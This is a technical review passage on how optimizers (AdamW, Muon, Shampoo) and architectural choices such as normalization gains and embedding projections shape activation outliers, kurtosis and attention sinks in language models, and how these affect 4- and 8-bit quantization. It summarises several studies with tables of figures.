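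A lower learning rate can reduce kurtosis but worsen perplexity. In the 125-million-parameter models with the standard architecture, lowering the peak rate from 0.001 to 0.0004 reduced kurtosis from 61.4 to 46.7 but raised perplexity by 0.13. With gated attention, kurtosis was 28.8 at both rates. Keeping the rate high for longer also increased kurtosis in models prone to outliers.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, varied the settings of AdamW in a Llama-style model with 7 billion parameters. Their baseline used a peak learning rate of 0.0003, a $\beta_2$ of 0.95, a weight decay of 0.1 and 100 billion training tokens. Each of the other rows in the table changes one of these settings or the final learning rate. The last two columns give the share of attention heads with a sink and the largest activation.

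| Change from baseline | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Peak learning rate 0.000075 | 11.8 | 18.6% | 1,447 |
| Peak learning rate 0.00015 | 10.7 | 31.8% | 2,251 |
| Peak learning rate 0.0006 | 10.0 | 51.5% | 3,773 |
| Peak learning rate 0.0012 | 10.2 | 39.2% | 2,723 |
| Learning rate held at its peak | 10.7 | 56.8% | 2,870 |
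| $\beta_2$ of 0.9 | 10.1 | 49.0% | 2,832 |
| $\beta_2$ of 0.999 | 10.7 | 20.9% | 1,855 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| 200 billion tokens | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |

The largest activation grew with the learning rate up to 0.0003, stayed about the same at 0.0006 and was smaller at 0.0012. The models with the two lowest rates predicted text worse, so they may have had smaller activations partly because they had learned less.

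These figures measure outliers less well than kurtosis does because they don't show how large the other coordinates were. They also depend on when training stops. Training on twice as many tokens halved the largest activation, and McClendon and colleagues found that large coordinates typically grow and then shrink. Two runs with different learning rates may be at different points in this process after the same number of tokens.

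Attention sinks also depend on the learning rate. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-style models with about 60 million parameters and found weaker sinks at lower learning rates, even when they added training steps to compensate.

Since SGD is equivariant at any learning rate, a higher rate can't by itself explain why large values line up with single coordinates. With Adam, a higher rate probably amplifies the alignment that per-weight scaling creates.

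### Second-moment decay

Adam keeps a running average of squared gradients over roughly the last $1/(1-\beta_2)$ steps, which is 10 steps at $\beta_2 = 0.9$, 20 at 0.95 and 1,000 at 0.999.

For a perfectly steady gradient, the length of this memory makes no difference, because the average of $g^2$ is the same over any period.

The result is different for a bursty gradient, such as one that is zero for thousands of steps, nonzero for one step, then zero again. With a $\beta_2$ of 0.999, the second moment is still tiny when the burst arrives, and momentum carries the weight a total of about $32\alpha$. With 0.95, the second moment responds more strongly to the burst, and the weight moves only about $6\alpha$. A higher $\beta_2$ therefore moves weights with rare gradients further.

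But a longer memory also slows a weight whose small, steady gradient is occasionally interrupted by a large one, because the large gradient keeps the second moment high for longer. If a steady gradient of 0.000001 is interrupted by a single burst of 0.001, the burst dominates the second moment for about 6,900 steps with a decay of 0.999 and about 210 steps with a decay of 0.95. If outliers grow along small, steady gradients, a shorter memory could make them larger.

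The optimizer hypothesis therefore makes no clear prediction about the effect of $\beta_2$. That effect depends on which kind of gradient drives the outliers, which researchers haven't established.

The measurements are also inconclusive. In the sweep by Sun and colleagues, which appears to be the only direct one, the largest activation was 2,832 at a second-moment decay of 0.9, 3,818 at 0.95 and 1,855 at 0.999. The model trained at 0.999 is hard to compare with the others because it predicted text noticeably worse. The models at 0.9 and 0.95 had the same perplexity, but two runs are too few to show a trend when other changes to training also change the largest activation by a factor of two.

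He and colleagues saw large outliers in some models trained with $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and in others trained with $\beta_2 = 0.95$, so neither value is necessary for outliers to form. The models also differed in other ways, so we can't estimate the effect of $\beta_2$ by comparing their kurtosis. A useful sweep would train several seeds at each value of $\beta_2$, retune the learning rate for each value and measure kurtosis throughout training.

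### Weight decay

AdamW shrinks every weight by a fraction $\alpha\lambda$ at each step. If Adam keeps pushing a weight by $\alpha$ in one direction, the weight stops growing when the two balance:

$$\alpha = \alpha\lambda\,|\theta|, \qquad |\theta| = \frac{1}{\lambda}.$$

With a decay of 0.1, Adam's limit on the size of a weight is 10, however small the gradient. Under SGD with the same kind of decay, the limit is $|g|/\lambda$, which is only 0.00001 for a steady gradient of 0.000001. Decay can therefore easily suppress growth from tiny gradients under SGD, while Adam's rescaling lets those weights grow much larger. Without decay, neither optimizer has such a limit.

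McClendon and colleagues trained their 51-million-parameter model with weight decay coefficients of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. More weight decay made the largest coordinate peak earlier and at a lower value. The peak value was roughly proportional to $\lambda^{-1/2}$, so doubling the weight decay lowered the peak by about 30%. Without weight decay, the coordinate didn't peak during the period they observed.

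A constant push would have made the peak proportional to $1/\lambda$. The observed dependence is weaker, which is consistent with either a fading push or random steps. The exponent comes from only four settings in one small model.

Another of their experiments tested the effect of decay more directly. They continued training from a checkpoint near the peak for 8,000 steps, with and without decay, on the same data in the same order. The median absolute activation at the sink token kept rising without decay, but with decay it fell by 11% over the period they compared, even though they held the learning rate constant. The largest coordinate levelled off under this constant rate instead of clearly declining.

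Weight decay thus affects the scale of ordinary coordinates as well as large ones, so smaller activations don't necessarily mean a weaker privileged basis. In one layer of the same model, the largest coordinate peaked around step 20,000 and then shrank, but its ratio to the median kept rising to about 400 because the median fell faster.

*Quantizable Transformers* (Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, 2023) also found that activation size and kurtosis changed differently when weight decay was applied to the normalization gains, which training code often exempts. In a 125-million-parameter OPT model, decaying the gains reduced the largest activation from 340 to 88, while average kurtosis went from 1,777 to 2,080. The uncertainty on the higher figure is 1,460, so kurtosis may not have risen, but it clearly didn't fall in proportion to the activations. Perplexity after rounding to 8 bits rose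 from 21.2 to 39.5.

As in the small model, removing weight decay increased the largest activation in Sun and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter runs, from 3,818 to 12,275. The model also predicted text slightly worse, and the share of heads with an attention sink fell from 46.0% to 33.8%. Gu and colleagues likewise found that moderate weight decay encourages sinks. The share of heads with one rose from 15.2% without decay to 41.1% at a coefficient of 0.5, then fell to almost zero at 5.0, where the model hardly worked. A stronger sink evidently doesn't require a larger activation. Sun and colleagues suggest that once a few coordinates dominate a token's normalized vector, making them larger has little further effect.

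### Training choices and 8-bit rounding

In 2023, Ahmadian and colleagues challenged the idea that outliers are an unavoidable consequence of scale. They trained 6-billion-parameter models with AdamW and varied weight decay, gradient clipping, dropout and number format, but not epsilon, $\beta_2$ or the learning rate. Their main measure was the drop in average performance on eight language tasks after rounding to 8 bits. The drop was 0.09% with a weight decay of 0.1 and 1.36% with 0.001.

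Gradient clipping seemed to make up for weak decay. Clipping scales down the whole gradient whenever its length exceeds a threshold, here 1. With a decay of 0.001, adding clipping eliminated the loss from rounding. Rescaling all gradients by the same constant would not change Adam's updates, but clipping shrinks only the unusually large ones, so it can change both the average gradient and the second moment.

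These results concern rounding, and the link between weight decay and outlier dimensions is weaker. Ahmadian and colleagues counted the coordinates that regularly lay more than four standard deviations above a token's mean, and found two with a weight decay of 0.1, none with 0.01 and two with 0.001. The evidence on dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network during training, is also mixed. More dropout made Ahmadian and colleagues' models more sensitive to rounding, but He and colleagues saw kurtosis rise from 25.6 to 46.7 when they removed dropout from their standard 125-million-parameter model.

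Ahmadian and colleagues then combined the best settings: a weight decay of 0.1, gradient clipping, no dropout and bf16. A 52-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 77.3 on the eight tasks before rounding and 77.4 after it. OPT-66B, the closest OPT model in size, lost about 42% of its performance on a similar set of tasks. The two models differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to any one setting, but the result shows that a large model trained with AdamW can tolerate simple 8-bit rounding. Such models may still have preferred coordinates, since the fully trained 6-billion-parameter model from the same recipe had seven coordinates above the four-standard-deviation threshold.

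## Muon and outlier-safe pretraining

Developers of several recent large language models have replaced Adam with Muon for most of the weights. Muon's steps don't depend on the axes of the residual stream, so if Adam's per-weight scaling causes the outliers, models trained with Muon should have far fewer of them. Yet in the main experiment on this question, switching to Muon in the usual way lowered excess kurtosis by only 13%. It fell to almost zero only when the researchers also removed the separate normalization gains for each channel and prevented the Adam-trained embeddings from introducing a preferred set of axes into the stream.

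### How Muon computes a step

*Gram Newton-Schulz*, a blog post about making Muon faster, gives the update for a weight matrix with gradient $G_t$ as

$$M_t = \mu M_{t-1} + G_t, \qquad W_t = W_{t-1} - \alpha\,\mathrm{polar}(M_t).$$

The first equation is ordinary momentum, with $\mu$ as the decay rate. The second uses the polar factor of the momentum matrix. Any matrix can be written as $U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ have perpendicular columns of length 1 and the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ holds the singular values. The polar factor, $UV^\top$, keeps the same directions but sets each singular value to 1.

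For example, a gradient might have the rows (3, 1) and (−0.01, 0.03). Because the rows are perpendicular, Muon only scales each to length 1, and its first step follows (0.95, 0.32) and (−0.32, 0.95). Adam's first step follows (1, 1) and (−1, 1). Both optimizers enlarge the second row about a hundredfold relative to the first, but Muon keeps each row's direction, while Adam turns both rows onto coordinate diagonals.

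Computing the exact polar factor is expensive, so Muon approximates it with the Newton-Schulz method. It first divides the matrix by its overall length, which brings all the singular values between 0 and 1. It then repeats

$$X \leftarrow aX + b\,(XX^\top)X + c\,(XX^\top)^2X$$

five times, with coefficients that can change from one repetition to the next. Each repetition leaves the singular vectors alone and replaces every singular value $s$ by $as+bs^3+cs^5$. A simpler textbook version, $1.5s-0.5s^3$, shows the effect. It takes a singular value of 0.5 to 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999.

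Muon is equivariant to rotations of the residual stream because a rotation changes only the singular vectors on the stream's side of the matrix, and the polar factor rotates with them. The Newton-Schulz approximation is also equivariant because it uses only products such as $XX^\top$, in which the rotation either cancels or factors out. In practice it runs in 16-bit arithmetic, so rounding makes the equivariance slightly inexact.

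Muon also limits how far a single step can move the stream. In the earlier example, an MLP block whose inner vector has 3,072 entries of magnitude 0.1 writes to a stream of 768 coordinates. If Adam changes every weight by 0.001 and all the signs line up, every coordinate shifts by about 0.3, for a total length of 8.5. A Muon step with the same root-mean-square change per weight shifts the stream by a total length of at most 0.3, or about 0.01 per coordinate if the shift is spread evenly. Thousands of steps in one direction could still produce a long vector, but the update does not favor vectors that lie along a coordinate.

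### The weights that Adam still trains

Most models trained with Muon also use Adam. Xu (2026), in *Survey of Optimizers*, explains that Muon's matrix operation suits the dense matrices inside the blocks but not every kind of parameter. Normalization gains are vectors, and the rows of an embedding matrix are used very unevenly because some tokens are much rarer than others. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which AdamW trains the embeddings, the output matrix and all scalar parameters.

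Models differ somewhat in which parameters Muon trains. *GLM-4.5* (2025) describes a large open model trained with Muon on everything except the word embeddings, biases and RMSNorm gains. The output matrix isn't among those exceptions, so Muon apparently trained it. Each Muon update was also rescaled so that its entries had a root mean square of 0.2 before multiplication by the learning rate. This makes the update similar in size to one from Adam and doesn't affect equivariance, since it multiplies the whole matrix by one number.

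The exceptions still tie the residual stream to its coordinate basis in two ways. Adam rescales embedding updates along the stream's axes, and separate gains for each coordinate break the rotation symmetry regardless of which optimizer trains them.

### An ablation with 1.4 billion parameters

In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to remove both remaining links. They combined Muon with two architectural changes and trained Llama-style models with 1.4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, using different combinations of these components.

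The first change is RMSNorm with a single learned gain, written $\gamma\,x/\lVert x\rVert$. This differs from the earlier formula only by a constant factor of $\sqrt d$, which $\gamma$ can absorb. In experiments with a fixed scale instead of a learned gain, one scale made the activations too small early in training and slowed learning, while another made training unstable later. A single learned gain avoids both problems and still treats every coordinate the same.

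The second change is an embedding projection, a learned square matrix $P$ between the embeddings and the stream. A similar matrix stands before the output matrix. If $e$ is a token's embedding, the stream starts at $Pe$ instead of $e$. Adam still trains $e$, but its coordinates are no longer those of the stream. Suppose the stream rotates by $R$, so that $P$ becomes $RP$ and the gradient $g$ at the start of the stream becomes $Rg$. The gradient for the embedding is then

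$$(RP)^\top(Rg) = P^\top R^\top R\,g = P^\top g,$$

exactly as before. Adam therefore takes the same steps for every rotation of the stream, and Muon, which trains $P$, rotates its own steps accordingly. Park and colleagues start each projection as an orthogonal matrix to preserve the lengths of the embeddings. After training, they multiply the projections into the neighbouring matrices, so the finished model has no extra parts.

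The table lists the results and the parts of each setup that still depend on the stream's coordinates. Perplexity is measured on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The last column gives perplexity after simple rounding of the weights, activations, and stored attention keys and values to 4 bits.

| Training setup | Parts tied to the coordinates | Excess kurtosis | Perplexity | Perplexity in 4 bits |
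|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | All weights, gains | 1,818.56 | 11.4 | about 80,000 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | Embeddings, gains | 1,575.12 | 11.4 | about 10,000 |
| The same, with embedding projection | Gains | 703.23 | 12.3 | 114.6 |
| Muon for embeddings too | Gains | 361.35 | 11.7 | about 800,000 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings and a single gain | Embeddings | 66.69 | 11.2 | 44.2 |
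| Muon, with Adam for embeddings and both changes | None | 0.04 | 11.2 | 19.6 |

The results fit the equivariance argument well. Excess kurtosis was near zero only in the setup where nothing was tied to the coordinates, and that model predicted text slightly better than the one trained with Adam. Some outliers remained when either separate gains or Adam-trained embeddings still acted on the stream. Park and colleagues suggest that outliers that form anywhere in the network spread through the rest of it. In their training curves, only the full combination kept kurtosis near zero throughout.

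The ablation also helps explain why Elhage and colleagues saw no improvement when they gave an Adam-trained model a single gain. Under Muon, the same change removed 96% of the excess kurtosis. If Adam's scaling and separate gains can each tie large values to coordinates, removing one may do little while the other remains. This would also explain why OrthoAdam failed in models with separate gains.

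Muon alone may have reduced the outlier more than the kurtosis figures suggest. Park and colleagues don't specify whether they computed kurtosis for each token or for many tokens together. If they did it for each token, the two highest figures may be close to the limit set by the width of the stream. If the stream has 2,048 coordinates, as in Kaul and colleagues' model of the same size, and a single coordinate causes all the excess, that coordinate would be about 184 times as large as the others with Adam, 121 times with Muon and Adam-trained embeddings, and 21 times after the switch to a single gain. On this reading, Muon alone made the outlier about a third smaller relative to the other coordinates.

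The ablation lacks two useful runs. The first is Adam with both architectural changes, and without it the ablation doesn't directly show that Muon is necessary. Muon probably is, since Adam would still train every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream along the stream's coordinates. Kaul and colleagues' 1.4-billion-parameter model, trained with Adam and a single gain, had a kurtosis of 352 even outside the first token. The second missing run uses Muon for every matrix and a single gain but no projection. By the equivariance argument, its kurtosis should also be close to 3.

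Using Muon for the embeddings would make the projection unnecessary, but Park and colleagues found that it slowed training by an additional 6% and resulted in slightly higher perplexity (11.7 compared with 11.4).

### Training on a trillion tokens

Park and colleagues then trained a model with the full combination on one trillion tokens, alongside an Adam model for comparison. With the full combination, kurtosis stayed low throughout training. The combination added only about 2% to training time and used a third less memory than Adam, because Muon doesn't store a second moment for each weight.

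Before rounding, the Adam model did slightly better than the outlier-free model, averaging 45.9 on ten benchmarks against 44.4. After rounding to 4 bits, the Adam model's average fell to 26.5, close to guessing on the multiple-choice tests, while the outlier-free model's fell to 35.7. Rotating the Adam model before rounding, as *QuaRot* does, recovered most of the lost performance, lowering its perplexity from about 14,476 to 16.62. The outlier-free model reached 14.38 with the same treatment. Rotation after training can therefore remove much of the practical harm from aligned outliers, though preventing them still gave the better result.

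The Adam baseline may have been unusually prone to outliers. Park and colleagues report training it with a peak learning rate of 0.005, five times the rate that Kaul and colleagues used, and higher rates usually produce larger outliers under Adam. The Muon model's rate was 0.0005, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because the optimizers scale their updates differently. A lower learning rate for Adam might have reduced the gap between the models, but it probably wouldn't have brought the Adam model's kurtosis close to 3.

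Many heads in the outlier-free model still had attention sinks, concentrating on the first tokens. Park and colleagues also looked for massive activations, meaning values more than six standard deviations from the mean, and found none. In the Adam model, heads with a sink gave most other tokens strongly negative scores before the softmax. The outlier-free model's scores were more balanced around zero. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so both patterns can send nearly all the attention to the first token.

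### Muon and Shampoo at opposite ends

A comparison of six optimizers seems harder to reconcile with the equivariance argument. In *Beyond Outliers*, Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) trained models with 50 million to 760 million parameters using AdamW and five matrix-based optimizers (Muon, Shampoo, SOAP, PSGD and Scion). They also trained models with 1.5 billion parameters using AdamW, Muon and Shampoo. They tuned each optimizer's settings other than learning rate on the smallest model, then tried several learning rates at each size.

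Muon consistently had the lowest max-to-median ratio, and Shampoo had the highest. The ratio rose with the learning rate for every optimizer. Muon's result agrees with the ablation, in which switching from Adam to Muon also reduced outliers. Shampoo's result is surprising because the basic form of Shampoo, like Muon, doesn't depend on rotations of the stream.

If a whole training setup were equivariant, its ratio would be about 5, the value for a random direction in a stream of this width, at any learning rate. The ratio rose with the learning rate in all six setups, which suggests that something in each setup still depended on the coordinates, whichever optimizer trained the main matrices.

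The architecture offers two likely candidates. Vlassis and colleagues used a variant of OLMo 2, an open language model that normalizes the output of each block just before adding it to the stream:

$$x \leftarrow x + \mathrm{RMSNorm}(f(x)).$$

If coordinate 7 has a gain of 10 and the others have gains near 1, every such addition is about ten times as large in coordinate 7. In a Pre-Norm model, the gains affect only each block's input, so they influence the stream less directly. The models also used the same matrix for the embeddings and the output. If Adam trained that matrix, as is common, it rescaled weights along the stream's axes at both ends of the network.

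The place of measurement also matters, because a ranking of optimizers at the last layer may not hold in the middle of the network. The learning-rate comparison used the vectors that enter the output matrix, and the comparison with rounding used the output of the last block. Both are at the end of the network, where activations are often unusual. Kaul and colleagues saw kurtosis rise in the last layers of two OrthoAdam models, and in the models of Mukhopadhyay and colleagues the blocks near the end removed most of the large values. Park and colleagues examined activations at several depths.

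None of this explains why Shampoo should be worse than Muon, but a difference in their updates might. According to Xu, Muon controls the singular values of each update, while Shampoo rescales the gradient using accumulated statistics about its rows and columns. Shampoo's updates can therefore have unequal singular values, so a step may stretch one direction much more than the rest. If this produces longer vectors, it would also amplify any small preference for the coordinates from the gains or embeddings.

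The implementation could also have introduced such a preference. Vlassis and colleagues count a second moment for every weight in Shampoo's memory use. The basic algorithm doesn't need these second moments, but some versions of Shampoo copy the length of each step from Adam, which would require them. Adam's step length depends on the coordinates, though copying only the length would not change the direction of Shampoo's step.

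The choice of metric probably explains less, since He and colleagues found that the max-to-median ratio and kurtosis usually agree. A more informative experiment would train one model with Muon and another with Shampoo, both with a single gain and embedding projections, and measure them at every layer. If both ratios fell to about 5, the gains and embeddings would account for the outliers. If only Muon's fell, Shampoo itself would have to be causing its outliers.

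### Low kurtosis and rounding error

The two studies' results on rounding also differ. Vlassis and colleagues trained the models of each size to the same loss, then rounded their weights and activations to 4 bits. After rounding, average accuracy on three benchmarks at 1.5 billion parameters was 63.9% with Shampoo, 62.5% with AdamW and 47.8% with Muon. Muon had the smallest outliers but the lowest accuracy, and neither the max-to-median ratio nor kurtosis predicted accuracy across the six optimizers.

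They explain this by tracking the error through the network. The error after a layer consists of the error inherited from earlier layers, the new error from rounding in that layer, and an interaction between the two. Outliers mainly affect the new error, but the inherited error was much larger in nearly all cases, and the linear layers of the Muon models amplified it most. Muon's poor accuracy after rounding is therefore not evidence that its models had hidden outliers.

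The ablation by Park and colleagues also shows that kurtosis is an unreliable guide to rounding error. The model trained entirely with Muon had less than a quarter of the excess kurtosis of the model with Adam-trained embeddings, but its perplexity in 4 bits was far higher. Rotating the vectors inside its MLP blocks before rounding reduced that perplexity from about 800,000 to 24.8, so most of the damage came from values inside those blocks. The nonlinear function gives the blocks preferred axes of their own.

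AdamW's good result in the comparison by Vlassis and colleagues suggests that their models had less severe outliers. Their best AdamW model of this size scored 67.9% before rounding, so 4-bit rounding lowered its score by only about five points, while the Adam models of Park and colleagues fell almost to chance. The studies differ in architecture, learning rate and amount of training. Vlassis and colleagues used about 20 tokens per parameter, and Park and colleagues used about 70 in their ablation. If AdamW hasn't produced serious outliers, Muon has less room to improve accuracy after rounding.

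### Other reports of large activations

*S2D* reports large outliers with Muon, but it used Muon only to fine-tune SigLIP2, an image model that AdamW had already trained. It measured the inner vector of an MLP block. Like SGD, Muon has no particular tendency to rotate existing outliers off their coordinates, so the result doesn't conflict with the finding that using Muon from the start can avoid outliers.

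In *Advancing Model Refinement*, Sander, Jalaian and Dasari (2026) originally reported that fine-tuning with Muon made language models more robust to rounding than fine-tuning with Adam. They later found that their software had replaced both optimizers with AdamW, and they advise readers not to rely on this finding.

More relevant evidence comes from models trained from scratch with Muon. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) compares AdamW and Muon in small mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many MLP blocks. At learning rates up to four times the best one, the largest values in the residual stream were two to three times as large with Muon as with AdamW. At eight times the best rate and above, they were larger with AdamW. The paper also cites a report on the model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next that found larger activations with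 Muon.

These are absolute sizes, so they don't show whether the vectors align with the coordinate axes. Tripling a vector's length without changing its direction also triples its largest entry. Muon could therefore produce longer vectors than AdamW and still have a weaker privileged basis. Comparing kurtosis before and after a random rotation would distinguish greater length from stronger alignment with the axes.

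### Large models trained with Muon

Muon is now common enough to test this in large models. *Gram Newton-Schulz* lists Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5 among the models trained with it, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* adds DeepSeek-V4. But the use of Muon is not enough reason to expect these models to be free of outliers. GLM-4.5, for example, did not use Muon for its embeddings and RMSNorm gains, and a similar setup in the ablation still had an excess kurtosis of 1,575. GLM-4.5 differs from that setup in size, architecture and learning rate, so its outliers could be more or less severe.

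A pair of Moonlight models would allow a better comparison. *Monarch-Muon* (2026) describes Moonlight-16B-A3B and Moonlight-A as having the same architecture and training data but different optimizers, Muon for one and AdamW for the other. After 42,000 steps they were about equally capable, scoring 61.9% and 61.3% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

*Monarch-Muon* examines the two models' weights instead of their activations. It measures how well a fixed pattern of blocks can approximate each weight matrix, compared with a random matrix of the same shape. The pattern is tied to the coordinates, so an unusually good fit would suggest structure along them. Most matrices in both models were close to random by this measure. The main exception was the AdamW model's query matrices. This is only weak evidence about the residual stream, because a few large coordinates would not necessarily produce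 a good fit. Measuring kurtosis at each layer of the two models would give a more direct comparison at 16 billion parameters.

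## Whether a coordinate-wise optimizer is enough to produce outliers

Adam would be a necessary cause of outliers if they never appeared without it, and a sufficient cause if they always appeared with it. It could also be a contributing cause, making outliers larger or more likely when other conditions hold.

Outliers can form without Adam. In the outlier-safe ablation, a model trained entirely with Muon still had an excess kurtosis of 361, probably because of its separate normalization gains. The equivariance argument requires only that something in training treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions.

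Sufficiency is easier to test, because one counterexample would disprove it. A counterexample is a model trained with Adam or another coordinate-wise optimizer that predicts text as well as an ordinary transformer and has few outliers. Several exist, and the largest has 13 billion parameters.

### Normalization variants and a block without normalization

He et al. trained 130-million-parameter transformers with AdamW, using LayerNorm, RMSNorm, or RMSNorm without trainable gains, in both Pre-Norm and Post-Norm arrangements. Every variant developed outliers. The Pre-Norm model without gains had the highest kurtosis, so removing the gains does little to prevent outliers while Adam still trains the other weights.

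They then removed all normalization from the stream. Transformers usually train badly without it, so their Outlier Protected block compensates in other ways. It multiplies each block's output by a constant below 1, smaller for deeper networks, before adding it to the stream. It also normalizes the queries and keys inside attention, which prevents the attention scores from growing so large that each token attends to only one other. Another constant, which is optional, rescales the inputs to the MLP's nonlinear function.

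With AdamW, the new block learned as well as the standard one and had much smaller outliers. At 1.2 billion parameters, both models reached a perplexity of 13.9. Kurtosis rose above 1,000 in one layer of the standard model but never went much above 20 in the new one. The 7-billion-parameter models had matching losses after 6 billion tokens, by which point average kurtosis had peaked at over 600 in the standard model and under 10 in the new one. AdamW therefore doesn't always produce extreme outliers, even at a size where Dettmers and colleagues found them in every layer.

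Adam still seems to cause some alignment in this architecture. The comparison with SOAP also included this architecture. Changing either the optimizer or the architecture removed most of the kurtosis, and changing both brought it close to its minimum of 1. He et al. suggest that the extreme outliers in large language models come from the interaction between Pre-Norm layers and coordinate-wise optimizers.

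However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of normalization, because the new block also shrinks each addition to the stream. That change alone reduced outliers in a 1.2-billion-parameter model that kept its normalization. Normalizing queries and keys may also have reduced them.

### Similarity between tokens

He and colleagues explain the effect of architecture through the similarity between the tokens' vectors. Their identity, which also helped to explain the results with SOAP, takes a simple form when all $n$ vectors have the same length and the average squared activation is 1. Dividing it by $n^2d$ gives

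$$\mathrm{Kurt}(X) + \frac{1}{n^2 d}\sum_{i\neq j}\left(X^\top X\right)_{ij}^2 = d\;\overline{\cos^2(x_\alpha, x_\beta)},$$

where the bar denotes an average over all pairs of tokens. The second term measures correlations between different coordinates and can't be negative, so kurtosis can't exceed the right side. In a stream of 1,000 coordinates and a long text, that limit is about 10 if every pair of tokens has a cosine of 0.1, and 640 if every pair has a cosine of 0.8. High kurtosis on this measure therefore requires token vectors that resemble each other. (If lengths differ, a few very long vectors can also produce it.)

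The measurements are consistent with this explanation. In the 1.2-billion-parameter Pre-Norm model, the layer whose kurtosis exceeded 1,000 also had the most similar token vectors; their average correlation peaked above 0.8. Kurtosis and correlation rose and fell at about the same steps. Shrinking the additions to the residual stream made the vectors less similar and the outliers smaller.

But the identity only limits kurtosis, so it doesn't prove that similarity causes outliers. Kurtosis can stay well below the limit if correlations between coordinates account for the rest. This happened with SOAP, which made token vectors more alike while kurtosis stayed low. He and colleagues acknowledge this gap and note that the link between similarity and outliers depends on using a coordinate-wise optimizer.

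Outliers could also cause the similarity between tokens, rather than result from it. If one coordinate is 30 at every token and the other 999 are independent standard normal values, the cosine similarity between any two tokens is about 900/1,899, or 0.47, compared with about 0 without the outlier.

### Training recipes without outliers

The 13-billion-parameter counterexample comes from *µnit Scaling* (2025), in which Narayan, Gupta and colleagues developed a recipe for training with FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. They trained all their models with Lion, a coordinate-wise optimizer like Adam. Standard models with 1, 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters had outliers in the inputs to their attention and MLP blocks, but models trained with the new recipe did not.

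The two 7-billion-parameter models give the best comparison. Both used FP8, and the final training loss was 2.231 with the standard recipe and 2.226 with the new one. At 13 billion parameters, the standard FP8 model failed to converge properly.

The new recipe moves LayerNorm to the end of each block and replaces plain addition with a weighted sum:

$$x \leftarrow \sqrt{1-\tau}\;x + \sqrt{\tau}\;\mathrm{LayerNorm}(f(x)).$$

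In the 7-billion-parameter model, $\tau$ was 0.3, so every update multiplies the existing stream by about 0.84. A large value that one block writes falls to 17% of its size after ten updates unless other blocks reinforce it. In a Pre-Norm model, it would stay until a block subtracted it. This decay may be why the outliers disappeared, but Narayan and colleagues don't identify the mechanism, and their recipe also changes the initial weights and the scaling of each layer. They compared the overall distributions of activations at every tenth layer instead of computing kurtosis, so a mild preference for some coordinates could remain.

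*TWEO* (Liang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty to the loss without changing the architecture. The penalty is the average of $(|x_i|/3)^4$ over the outputs of all layers, with a weight of 0.01. In a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, it reduced the largest activation during training from 823 to 17 and improved perplexity from 20.04 to 18.68. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the penalty, activations never exceeded about 20.

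This result is weak evidence about whether a coordinate-wise optimizer is enough to produce outliers, because the penalty itself depends on the coordinates. For a vector of length 30 in a stream of 1,000 coordinates, the average penalty is 10 if the vector lies along one coordinate and 0.01 if it has equal magnitude in every coordinate. Rotating a model so that its large vectors are spread across many coordinates therefore lowers the new loss. The experiment does show that language models can perform well without large coordinates.

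Liang and colleagues also argue that outliers don't come from the data. When they fed random noise to a trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, activations still exceeded 1,000. Real text produced only values below 10 in a randomly initialized copy of the model. This shows that the trained weights produce large values for almost any input. It doesn't rule out a role for the data during training, because the weights were learned from text.

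### Why the first token may need a large vector

Some explanations of massive activations don't involve the optimizer. The most common one starts from softmax, which forces every head to attend to something. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that in Llama and other widely used models the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of heads.

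The first token can absorb spare attention in any text only if its key hardly depends on which token it is. Sun and colleagues show how a very long vector produces such a key. Suppose the vector of every possible first token has a component of length 1,000 in the same direction, plus its own content of length 30. After RMSNorm, the vectors of any two first tokens have a cosine of about 0.999, so every head receives nearly the same input whichever token comes first. In the seven Llama and Qwen models they examined, between 98.4% and 99.9% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first.

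This explains why a long vector could be useful, but not why it should lie along a few coordinates. The key matrix can learn to read any fixed direction, and rotating the whole stream would leave the attention pattern unchanged.

A model can also have attention sinks without massive activations. Sun and colleagues changed the architecture of their 7-billion-parameter model but kept the AdamW training recipe. Each row below shows one change to the baseline.

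| Change from baseline | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Pre-Norm) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra RMSNorm on each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, with input normalization only on queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh in place of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Linear layer in place of the MLP | 12.5 | 58.9% | 688 |
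| Attention blocks in place of MLP blocks | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |
| Attention heads of dimension 8 instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |

DynamicTanh applies a bounded function to each coordinate separately, so one large coordinate no longer shrinks the others. A large vector norm therefore can't mask the token's own content, yet the model with DynamicTanh had the most attention sinks of the three models with altered normalization. The first token must have become recognizable in some other way.

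The three normalization changes cut the largest activation by 86% to 98% without raising perplexity, which is further evidence that AdamW alone doesn't produce massive activations. It is less clear whether any privileged basis remained, because a value of 92 could still be far above the other coordinates, and the table doesn't show their size.

### Gradients that collect at the first token

Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, propose that massive activations help to control gradients during training. If token $t$ gives weight $a_{ts}$ to token $s$, its output includes $a_{ts}$ times the value vector $v_s$. The gradient for that value vector is therefore

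$$\nabla_{v_s} L = \sum_{t\ge s} a_{ts}\, g_t,$$

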